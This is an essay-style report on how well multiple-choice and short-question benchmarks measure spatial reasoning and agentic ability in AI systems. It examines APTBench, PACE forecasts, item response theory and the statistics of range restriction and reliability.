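Spatial reasoning tests can't be changed in the same way to require the examinee to produce an answer. Wang and colleagues kept the answer options for rotation and paper folding because the answers are complex images, and they considered generating such images beyond the scope of current evaluation. The examinee therefore never draws the unfolded sheet. It only has to choose the drawing that is consistent with the folds, and it can reject each of the others by finding one misplaced hole.

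At least in principle, tests that use cube figures can avoid this problem by giving each figure as a list of positions and asking the examinee to write the rotated figure as another list. For example, a figure might have four cubes at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). A quarter turn around the vertical axis sends each position (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z), so the answer is (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (−1,1,0) and (−1,1,1). A program can grade this answer instantly, and the examinee has no options to eliminate.

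But a language model could then solve the problem with arithmetic and never picture anything. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in their results. One of their tasks is to mentally fold a flat net into a cube and say what it would look like. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% when the faces carried one kind of pattern and 35% on a supposedly harder level with patterns of coloured dots. Its written reasoning showed that it had turned the dots into a grid of positions in text, which it couldn't do so easily with lines. On problems about gears and levers, it often used physics formulas instead of imagining the movement.

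These are the model's equivalent of noticing that two arms are parallel. They weaken a test of visualisation, since the score no longer shows whether the model can visualise. If the purpose is to find out whether a system can predict where a part will end up, a correct calculation is as good as a mental picture, provided the system can also read the starting positions from its camera images. A test that supplies the coordinates doesn't measure whether the system can do that.

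Building something also requires working out the order of steps. Someone assembling a shelf has to choose a sequence in which every piece can still be reached and nothing falls over halfway. Asking them to pick the correct finished shelf from four pictures tests only whether they know what it should look like. The block-moving task in SpatialViz-Bench comes closer to testing planning, since it asks for the sequence of moves that turns one arrangement into another under gravity. But the options give complete sequences, so a model can check each one without having to come up with a plan.

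The gap is widest in navigation. *Investigating sex differences, cognitive effort, strategy, and performance* notes that people with better mental rotation scores also tend to navigate better. A rotation test is therefore a reasonable clue to someone's sense of direction, but finding your way through a town also involves remembering landmarks, keeping track of turns and noticing when a street isn't where you expected it. Comparing cube figures on paper requires none of these. SpatiaLab's spatial navigation category includes questions about whether a path exists or how to avoid an obstacle, but the model answers them from images that someone else has chosen. It doesn't decide where to look next, and nothing changes as a result of its answer.

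The arrow-moving task in SpatialViz-Bench tests one part of navigation: keeping track of position and direction over a series of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% on it, while a small group of graduate students scored 90%. On the block-moving task, which adds a third dimension and gravity, the model scored only 35% and the students 87.5%. Its high score for following moves on a flat grid thus poorly predicted its score on a task that looks closely related.

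Long routes show why answer options and feedback both matter. Suppose a system tracks each turn correctly 95% of the time and any mistake makes its final position wrong. After ten turns, it will be right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it guessed at random among four options on the remaining routes, it would score about 70%.

In a real building, a system that misses a turn ends up in a corridor that doesn't match its expected route. If it notices this and turns back, it may reach the right room nearly every time, in which case both 60% and 70% are too low. A system that never notices may keep walking confidently in the wrong direction, and a mistake at the second turn can make it misinterpret everything it sees afterward. The written test gives neither system this feedback, so its scores can't distinguish between them.

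A test of navigation has to let the examinee move. It could take a system through an unfamiliar building once, then ask it to retrace the route, point towards the entrance from a room with no windows, or find a shortcut it has never used. The shortcut is the most revealing task, because a system could retrace the route from a memorised list of turns but would need something like a map to find a new one. A multiple-choice version would have to list possible shortcuts, so the system would have less exploring to do.

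Current models can do very well on some tests in which they have to act and learn from the results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a nearly perfect score on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. But those puzzles take place on a flat grid, where nothing is hidden behind anything else and a wrong move is usually easy to see. They don't test how a robot fetching a box from a cluttered storeroom would cope with a shelf that blocks its view, or whether it could find its way back after somebody moved the trolley it was using as a landmark.

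## What is lost when an agent's work is turned into multiple-choice questions?

Suppose a shopping website charges some customers twice for delivery, and an AI agent has to fix it. The agent has to set subgoals, such as reproducing the fault and finding its cause. It can type any command, so its choice of actions is open-ended. After each action, it has to read the feedback, which might be an error message or test results. It also has to notice and repair any errors it introduces, such as breaking the checkout page, and know when to stop.

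A question writer can turn any of these parts of agentic ability into a multiple-choice item, for example by showing an error message and asking what caused it. But in the real job, the parts depend on each other. An agent that misreads the error message will set a bad subgoal, and everything it reads afterwards will be about the wrong code.

Medical schools have long had this problem. In 1990 George Miller, an American medical educator, divided the assessment of doctors into four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. At the first level a student recalls facts, and at the second the student applies them to a case on paper. At the third the student examines an actor who plays a patient, and the fourth is a doctor's daily practice. Multiple-choice questions can reach the second level, as Hift's case of the young woman with nosebleeds does. Most agent benchmarks are at the third, because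 the agent acts, but in a copy of software or a website that researchers have set up for the test.

### Cutting a finished job into questions

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) converts agents' work into questions to compare base models, which are language models that developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions or use tools. Base models struggle to operate a harness, the software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions. Qin and colleagues therefore made 5,982 questions from software and web research tasks that people or agents had already completed. Just over 70% are multiple choice. In the rest, the model writes something short, such as the next command.

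In one of their examples, an agent has to find out which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 attended. It searches for the election result, finds that Badra Gunba won, searches for his education, and stops.

To make a question, Qin and colleagues cut a record like this after some step, T. If T is 1, the model being tested sees the task and the results of the first search, and must choose the next step. The answer counted as correct is the step the agent actually took, a search for Gunba's education. Another language model writes five distractors by degrading that step according to a set of rules. A distractor might be to end the task, search for the election result again, open an irrelevant page, or call a tool by a slightly wrong name.

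If T is 2, the keyed answer is to stop, but the search results at that point conflict. Two pages say Gunba entered the Abkhazian State University, and two others say he graduated from an agrarian university in Saratov. The word "agrarian" in the task makes Saratov more likely, but a careful researcher might still open a page to check. The rules for final steps treat further browsing as a mistake. The model that writes the distractors has the correct answer to the task, but the model taking the test doesn't, so it can't be sure that checking is a waste of time.

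For planning questions about software, the options scored as wrong are plans that the agent made later in the same job. In one example, the option scored as correct is to rerun a script that triggers the bug, and one scored as wrong is to check whether the change affected other tests, though many programmers would do that first.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged 43% of them invalid, because the key was wrong or another option was equally right. Among the questions about handling errors, the figure was 90.5%. Yu and colleagues relied on automated review and were presenting a rival method, so the exact percentages need independent checking. But some of the faults are beyond dispute, such as a question with two identically worded options, only one of which counted as correct.

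Better question writing could remove these faults, but even perfect questions of this kind would leave out a good deal.

| Part of agentic ability | What the questions keep | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting subgoals | Choosing the best of several plans | Coming up with a plan |
| Choosing actions | Picking one step, or writing one command | Acting many times in a row, with no list |
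| Reading feedback | Reading long records of commands and results | Feedback on the model's own actions |
| Repairing errors | Choosing a remedy for an error that someone has reported | Noticing the error, and coping if the remedy fails |
| Knowing when to stop | Choosing to stop where the recorded agent stopped | The cost of stopping too early or too late |

The questions test reading better than they test an agent's other skills. Some of the records are longer than a chapter of a novel, and a model that loses track of what is in them will do badly.

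The most serious loss is that the model never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Suppose it answers the first Abkhazia question by choosing to end the task. An agent that did this would finish without naming a university. In the test, the model loses one mark, and the next question shows it a record in which someone has already searched for Gunba's education. Every question starts from the point a successful agent had reached, so a model that recovers well from its errors gets the same score as one that never recovers.

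Qin and colleagues kept only successful jobs, but an agent may have made and fixed errors along the way. The questions can therefore show a model how another agent recovered from its mistakes.

### The same problem in two forms

Yu and colleagues compared how well base models choose a step with how well they produce one. They replayed successful programming jobs by newer agents and reran the software's tests after each change to find the decisive step, the first at which the tests passed. In the multiple-choice version, a base model chose between that step and three alternatives that had failed the same tests. In the other, it took over just before the decisive step and had up to three steps to finish the job. The table gives results for five of the ten base models, on tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE.

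| Base model | Chose the right step (blind guessing: 25%) | Produced a working fix at least once in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 Preview | 50.8% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.3% | 37.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 46.1% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.7% | 1.7% |

Hy3 Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro did equally well at choosing, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed more than twice as many of the programs. The two versions used different selections of tasks, so the columns aren't directly comparable. On a second set of tasks, the two models were much closer (61% and 68% in eight tries). Even the production version left out most of an agent's work, because a stronger agent had already done everything up to the last few steps.

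Yu and colleagues gave six base models whole tasks from the beginning. Five solved none, and the sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20%. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that the same Qwen model solved 34% of tasks from the same benchmark with a different set-up, and that all six base models in its comparison had some success. The harness probably explains part of the difference. If a model can identify the right fix for a bug but can't produce a command in the form the harness expects, a test that requires it to act will understate its ability. Qin and colleagues therefore had a good reason to avoid such tests, although they underestimated how well base models can do on them.

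The puzzles in *ACPBench* (2024) isolate the effect of the options more neatly. Each describes a small world, such as a set of parcels and trucks. In one type of question, the model picks the one possible action from a short list. In a later version, *ACPBench Hard*, the model must list every possible action itself. Suppose a truck could drive to any of four towns or load any of three parcels. The multiple-choice question includes only one of these seven actions, alongside impossible ones, so a model can answer correctly while overlooking the other six. Anyone making a plan needs all seven, because the best action may be one the question leaves out.

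Less is lost when multiple choice comes at the end of an agent's work instead of replacing it. In the benchmark BixBench, an agent analyses biological data by running code. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes the two ways the benchmark's makers score the result. For the open version, a model compares the agent's answer with an expert's. For the multiple-choice version, a second model reads the agent's answer, the record of its analysis and the options, and picks one of the options. By then the agent has analysed the data and answered without seeing the options, much as in the experiment where Raman and colleagues withheld the options until a model had finished reasoning.

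The second model can still turn an agent's nearly correct answer into a correct one. It could also find the right result in the record of the analysis when the agent had misreported it, but *Rethinking the AI Scientist* prevents this by not giving the model that record.

Both versions of BixBench give the agent a specific question. *BixBench3* (2026) instead provides the raw data and research objective of a published study, with some guidance on methods, and the agent has to carry out the whole analysis. Graders assess 138 pieces of work across 20 studies.

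### Knowing what to do and doing something else

A model may state the right choice and then act differently. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a game in which a model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from ten buttons. Each button's reward varies randomly, and some buttons give more on average than others. If the model settles too early on a button that gave a high reward once, it may never find a better one.

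A standard method called upper confidence bound solves this by giving each button a score. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time the player presses that button. The player always presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues told Google's Gemma 2 27B model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them.

The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations, but when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. More often, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues give the share of these "greedy" presses as 58% in their results and 64% in their introduction. The model could have scored near 87% on multiple-choice questions about which button to press next.

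Gemma 2's weakness was in gathering information. When Schmied and colleagues had every button pressed once at the start, the model played nearly as well as the standard method. Most written questions help in a similar way, because they supply the facts that an agent would otherwise have to find. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is small by current standards. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly, but they didn't test any.

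### Errors over a long task

An agent's small errors add up over a long job. If any error ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

Most errors don't ruin a job if the agent catches them. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. If errors are independent and repairs cost nothing, the chance of success is

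(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Steps right first time | Errors repaired | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | None | 36% |
| 98% | Half | 61% |
| 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | None | 8% |
| 95% | 90% | 78% |

A test made of single steps would rank an agent that gets 98% of steps right above one that gets 95% right. But if the first never repairs its errors and the second repairs nine in ten, the second can be more than twice as likely to finish a long job. A reader who used the single-step scores to predict performance on whole jobs would overestimate the first agent and underestimate the second.

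In real work, some errors can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and one misunderstanding can cause a series of bad steps. An agent may also run out of time to repair its mistakes.

*AgencyBench* (2026) gives some idea of how much models differ in using feedback. Agents attempted long tasks, then a simulated user told them what was wrong and let them try again. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 28.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 53.1% by the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 21.9% to 40.6%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast improved less. A second attempt would help somewhat even without feedback, because results vary by chance. These figures are also weak evidence of whether the agents would have noticed their faults alone, since the simulated user pointed them out.

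### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent doing a long job must also be right consistently, and an average score can hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

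The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right, and they solved every family at least once. But on average they solved 85.8% of families consistently, across repeated attempts and variants. The weakest of the 18 models solved nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in testing, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on easy questions in general. They also left out multi-step tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and a text-only agent would avoid those.

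Agents show the same pattern on longer tasks. According to Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, which describes a set of programming benchmarks, agents that try a task three times are two to three times more likely to succeed at least once than to succeed every time. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, a base model called MiMo-V2.5 solved an average of 37.7% of 500 tasks per attempt, but only 82 of them (16.4%) in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would almost never have solved one eight times in a row. So it could solve some tasks reliably, and its average score combined these with tasks it solved only occasionally, by chance.

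A multiple-choice test could also measure consistency if researchers repeated each question with the options in a new order and gave credit only if every answer was right. Guessing would then rarely succeed, since a blind guesser would get a four-option question right four times in a row once in 256 attempts on average. Few benchmarks report scores this way, and such scores would still not show whether a model can recover from an error.

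### Why a narrow range hides a relationship

Qin and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to agentic ability. They compare base models' scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that an agent has to fix. Six models had MMLU scores between 86 and 88, but their SWE-bench Verified scores differed by up to 30 points.

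This shows that no one could have used MMLU scores to decide which of the six to choose. It is much weaker evidence that knowledge and agentic ability are unrelated, because the MMLU scores hardly varied. If everyone scored 49 or 50 out of 50 on a written driving test, the scores would be almost useless for predicting who drives best, even if knowing the rules mattered a great deal.

Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose two tests have a correlation of r across all models. If a researcher looks only at a group in which the spread of scores on the first test is a fraction u of the full spread, the expected correlation becomes

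ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. If r is 0.9 and u is 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.20. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance. The 30-point gap may also be partly due to the training each company gave its model after the base version, which a test of the base version can't measure.

Qin and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between APTBench and SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues checked this with ten other pairs of base and finished models, and got correlations of 0.94 for the software questions and 0.96 for the web research questions. The finished models scored from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a wide range that makes a correlation easier to detect. The contrast with MMLU is not entirely fair, because Qin and colleagues used different models for each comparison. Some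 models in the MMLU comparison had no public base version to test.

The range of scores can also narrow on agent benchmarks. By September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking had scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so almost any test would correlate poorly with SWE-bench Verified among today's leading models. Those scores also overstate how much of the work is ready to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the software's maintainers accepted fixes at a rate about 24 points below the benchmark's pass rate.

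A high correlation does not show that a test covers an ability. Scores on the web research questions predicted success at fixing software slightly better than scores on the software questions did, which suggests that both partly reflect a model's general capability. Scores on the error-handling questions correlated at 0.87 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, even though Yu and colleagues judged nine in ten of those questions invalid.

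*Youtu-LLM* (2025), which introduces a small language model, uses APTBench instead of running base models as agents, and concludes from the scores that the model's "agentic capabilities" are close to those of a model twice its size. The correlations give some support for using the scores to rank base models, but none for the idea that either model can notice and correct its own mistakes.

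## Can scores on short questions predict how well a system acts?

The best reply to the charge of underrepresentation is that a test may predict an ability without covering it. A written driving test, for example, can sometimes predict how people will drive. A company that wants a model to repair its software may not care whether a test covers agentic ability, as long as the scores predict it. Agent tests are slow and expensive, so accurate predictions from short questions would be useful even if nobody knew why they worked.

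### Agreeing with the right tests

Two tests of the same ability should give similar results, even if only one is multiple choice. Psychologists call evidence of this convergent validity. A test should also agree less closely with tests of other abilities, and evidence of this is called discriminant validity. A spatial test that correlates as highly with vocabulary tests as with other spatial tests probably isn't measuring anything specifically spatial.

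In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both. Researchers measure at least two abilities, or traits, by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example below, a group of models answers multiple-choice questions about finding routes and about fixing software, then finds routes through a simulated building and fixes real software. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

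| | Routes, multiple choice | Software, multiple choice | Routes, in action | Software, in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Software, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Routes, in action | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| Software, in action | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | (0.85) |

The correlation of 0.60 between the two software tests is weak evidence that the multiple-choice version measures the ability to fix software, because multiple-choice questions about routes predict software repair almost as well, at 0.50. The route questions and the repair test share neither an ability nor a format, so their correlation must come from something broader, such as some models being better at everything. Testing the same ability raises the correlation by only 0.10, while using the same format raises it by 0.30, to the 0.80 between the two multiple-choice tests. The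 tests therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement that tests of the same ability correlate more highly than tests that share only a method.

APTBench's results raise a similar doubt, because its web research questions forecast software repair slightly better than its software questions did.

### Forecasting from 100 questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast agents' scores without converting the agents' work into questions. They collected 14 models' results on more than 44,000 existing questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. The questions cover academic knowledge, mathematics, planning, programming, pictures and tool calling, in which a model writes a request for another program to carry out.

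They used these results to forecast scores on four agentic benchmarks. GAIA consists of research questions that require browsing and other tools. SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds bugs whose reports include images such as screenshots. In SWT-bench, the agent writes a software test that fails before a bug is fixed and passes afterward. All the agents used the same harness, OpenHands.

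For each agentic benchmark, the method measures every short question's relevance by the rank correlation between models' results on the question and their scores on the benchmark. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. The most relevant questions fill part of the 100 places. To fill the rest, the method multiplies relevance by a second number, which is high for questions that contribute most to the main patterns across the whole pool.

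A model's forecast is a weighted sum of its results on the chosen questions:

forecast = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here x is a model's score on a question, from 0 to 1, and w are the weights that best fit the known agentic scores. Song and colleagues make a separate forecast from each of the two parts of the selection, then combine the forecasts. They also resample the agentic tasks during fitting, so the weights depend less on a few lucky successes.

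To test the method, they left out each of the 14 models in turn, chose and weighted the questions using the other 13, and forecast the missing model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
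| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The short questions cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. Using 25 questions worked nearly as well as using 100, with an average error of 4.0 points and 84% of pairs in the right order. With 500 questions, 89% of pairs were in the right order.

The small errors are not very impressive, because a forecast can hardly miss by much when all the models have similar scores. Song and colleagues also tried lasso, a standard statistical method that selects and weights questions in one step. On SWE-bench Verified, its forecasts missed by only 2.8 points, but the order in which they ranked the models had almost no relation to the true order (a rank correlation of 0.15).

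PACE's forecasts were better, but their ordinary correlation with the actual SWE-bench Verified scores was 0.61. Forecasts with that correlation can reduce the typical error by at most about a fifth compared with predicting the group average for every model (√(1 − 0.61²) ≈ 0.79). The rank correlations and the share of correctly ordered pairs are better evidence that the method works.

### Which questions did the forecasting?

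Song and colleagues don't divide the chosen questions by answer format, but their counts by benchmark and skill allow a rough division.

| Agentic benchmark | Planning puzzles (PlanBench) | Visual puzzles (VisualPuzzles) | Web page images (VisualWebBench) | Code | Tool calling | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 29 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 29 | 34 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
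| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 7 | 33 |
| SWT-bench | 56 | 5 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

PACE is good evidence that short questions can forecast agentic scores, but it doesn't show how well multiple-choice questions would do alone, because its selection mixes formats. Multiple choice probably makes up between an eighth and a half of the 400 places. VisualPuzzles, which is multiple choice, supplies 54. VisualWebBench supplies another 84 but mixes multiple choice with written answers, and there are more multiple-choice questions under "Other". The largest source is PlanBench, with 122 places, and most of its puzzles require the model to write something out, such as a plan. Code and tool calling make up about 16% of the selection.

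Many of the chosen questions have little to do with the tasks they are used to predict. Agents on SWT-bench have to write code, but none of the 100 questions chosen to predict their scores involve code or tool calling. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are all text, but 65 of the 100 questions chosen for it involve pictures. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguish between them. The method also ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, so it can choose a question that better agents tend to get wrong.

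Song and colleagues nevertheless interpret the selection as evidence of the skills each agentic benchmark requires. That goes too far, since an agent doesn't need to look at pictures to fix a bug described in words. The method selected these questions for how they sort the models, and a question can do that well without requiring any of the skills an agent uses.

If scores on the short questions accurately forecast agentic performance, they carry information about it, at least among models like those in the study, but answering the questions may not involve setting subgoals or recovering from mistakes. Researchers could check whether a test covers a skill by changing that skill and seeing whether the score changes. For example, suppose a harness hides every error message from an agent. The agent will repair fewer mistakes and finish fewer jobs, but its answers to the 100 short questions will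 stay the same, so the forecast won't change.

### The risk of using so few models

Fourteen models are very few for choosing among 44,000 questions, because some questions will match the models' ranking by luck. Suppose six of the 13 models used for selection get a question right, and the question has nothing to do with agentic ability. The chance that those six are exactly the six best agents is 1 in 1,716. Among 44,000 such questions, there would be about 26 that only the six best agents get right and about 26 that only the six worst get right. The method counts both groups of questions as equally relevant.

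Forecasting a model that played no part in selecting the questions guards against this, since questions that matched by luck shouldn't help with a new model. Lasso's average error was 0.5 points for the models it had learned from, but 5.7 points for the ones left out. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

But the models left out weren't very different from the rest. Eleven of the 14 were closely related to another model in the group, as Claude Opus 4.5 is to 4.6 and Kimi K2 is to K2.5, so a forecast for one could rely on questions that suited the other. Forecasts might be less accurate for a model from an unfamiliar developer.

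The correlations are also imprecise. With 14 models, a rank correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. The result for SWE-bench Verified also depended heavily on resampling the agentic tasks. Without that step, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.39.

The picture questions may have helped the forecasts partly by separating models that accept images from models that don't. Some of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, take only text and may have failed these questions because they couldn't see the pictures. Those failures would help the forecasts as long as the text-only models also happened to be weaker agents.

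### A general ability, or just size?

Scores on short questions can predict performance on very different work if some models are better than others at nearly everything. Researchers can use factor analysis to look for such a general ability, but a factor shared by every benchmark may also reflect something simpler.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed published results for many models on varied short tasks. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which appeared to represent model size. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together across models of very different sizes.

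Height predicts reading ability among schoolchildren in the same way, because older children are both taller and better readers. But height isn't a measure of reading ability, and it would be almost useless for predicting which pupils in a single class read best. Scores on short questions have much the same limitation for someone choosing between two models of similar size.

Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI system's size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this model. The model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than a method based on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a system's performance to its size. So size seems to explain much of the agreement between benchmarks, but systems also differ in narrower abilities.

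Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released by an American research institute in September 2026, looks for abilities at the level of single questions. It uses item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing. In one common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability is one unit above b has a 73% chance if a is 1 and a 95% chance if a is 3.

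BenchMIRT extends this idea to several abilities at once. Ai2 applied it to 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labelling what each benchmark measured. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety.

The reasoning benchmarks included multiple-choice tests, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and MATH, which has free-response problems. Answer format didn't form a main dimension, which fits the high correlations between formats in many human exams. A smaller format effect could still exist within the reasoning dimension. Since the 16 benchmarks covered only reasoning and safety, the analysis can't show whether agentic ability would form a third dimension.

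BenchMIRT also found a failure of discriminant validity in BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that researchers usually count as a safety test. BBQ scores followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a taxi, and the model has to keep track of who did what. A low score might therefore mean either that the model is prejudiced or that it got confused.

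The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, treating whole benchmarks rather than single questions as the items. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, so it can compare models that weren't all given the same tests. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

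A single number summarises models well only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. The index can't prove that one general ability causes this pattern, because its calculation assumes a single ability.

### New models, new harnesses and training for the test

Forecasts depend on a stable relationship between scores on short questions and performance on agentic work. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts may be less accurate for models with a new design or kind of training, and recommend updating the group of models used for fitting.

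A text-only model trained specifically to repair software could be an excellent agent and still fail most of the picture questions used to forecast SWE-bench Verified scores, so its forecast would be too low. A model that is good at picture questions but bad at repairing software could get a forecast that is too high. Someone would have to run the models as agents to discover either error.

A forecast from short questions gives one figure per model, but the same model can score differently when its harness changes. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got two different results on software tasks with different set-ups, and a single forecast can't match both. All four of PACE's agentic benchmarks used OpenHands, and Song and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with other harnesses.

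Developers can also train a model on the questions used for forecasting. The forecast is a weighted sum, so learning the answer to a question with a positive weight raises the forecast by that weight, even if the model is no better as an agent. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the questions secret, replacing them regularly or drawing a fresh set for each test.

When people use a forecast to choose or reward models, developers have a reason to train models to do well on it, so it may not stay as accurate as it was in an early study.

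### Choosing between near-equals

Forecasts are least useful when two models have similar scores, which is often when a buyer most wants help. PACE's forecasts are off by 3.8 points on average. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the forecasts will put two models in the right order about 93% of the time when their true scores differ by 10 points, but only about 67% of the time when they differ by 3. That is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

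The Epoch Capabilities Index also separates leading models poorly. In Epoch AI's list of scores through summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, both well inside that interval. But GPT-4o scored about 129, so the index easily separates models from different generations.

Systems with nearly equal overall scores can also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks. A two-point lead also may not last. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166 rather than 164 in *The Epoch Brief*, perhaps because new benchmark results had come in.

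In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements on average. The two models also have nearly equal scores on the index, but their equal results on these tasks may be partly due to chance. With only 11 tasks, changing one from complete failure to complete success raises a model's average by 9 points.

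Hong and colleagues still count a score of 65% as a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions of the two models alongside four others. None of the six met the employee standard either, including the two that scored highest on the index. Buyers can use the index to compare models, but a lead on it doesn't show whether a model's work will be good enough to use.

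Short questions can miss failures like one in the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. If a multiple-choice question had described the missing answers and offered "the limit was too low" as an option, GPT-6 Astra might well have chosen it, but in the actual task nobody suggested that anything was wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement.

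A model's ranking can also vary between kinds of realistic work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, but did badly at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could therefore need different forecasts of how well the same two models would perform.

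## Do tests built from real tasks avoid the problem?

The obvious remedy for a test that leaves out practical work is to have people, or AI systems, do that work. Messick warned that a test built from realistic tasks may cover less of a field, because the tasks take so long that there is room for only a few. Around 1990, when several states were trying out practical tests of science and mathematics, American researchers measured how serious this problem was.

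### How many practical tasks does a score need?

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed practical tests of schoolchildren, sailors and marines. Fifth- and sixth-graders did experiments to find out which of three paper towels soaked up the most water, or whether woodlice prefer damp places to dry ones. Marine riflemen set up helicopter landing zones and measured distances on maps while two examiners marked each step right or wrong.

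Shavelson and colleagues split the variance in scores by source. Suppose Ann and Ben each do the paper towel and woodlouse experiments. If Ann does better on both, that reflects a general difference between them, which is what the testers want to find. If two examiners give Ann's work different marks, the variance comes from the examiners. If Ann does better with paper towels and Ben with woodlice, it comes from a person-by-task interaction. In that case, if the test had only one experiment, which child scored higher would depend on which experiment the testers chose.

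This interaction was the main source of error in all five groups below. Examiners hardly disagreed, so one well-trained examiner would have been enough.

| Group | Variance from person-by-task interaction | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science experiments | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
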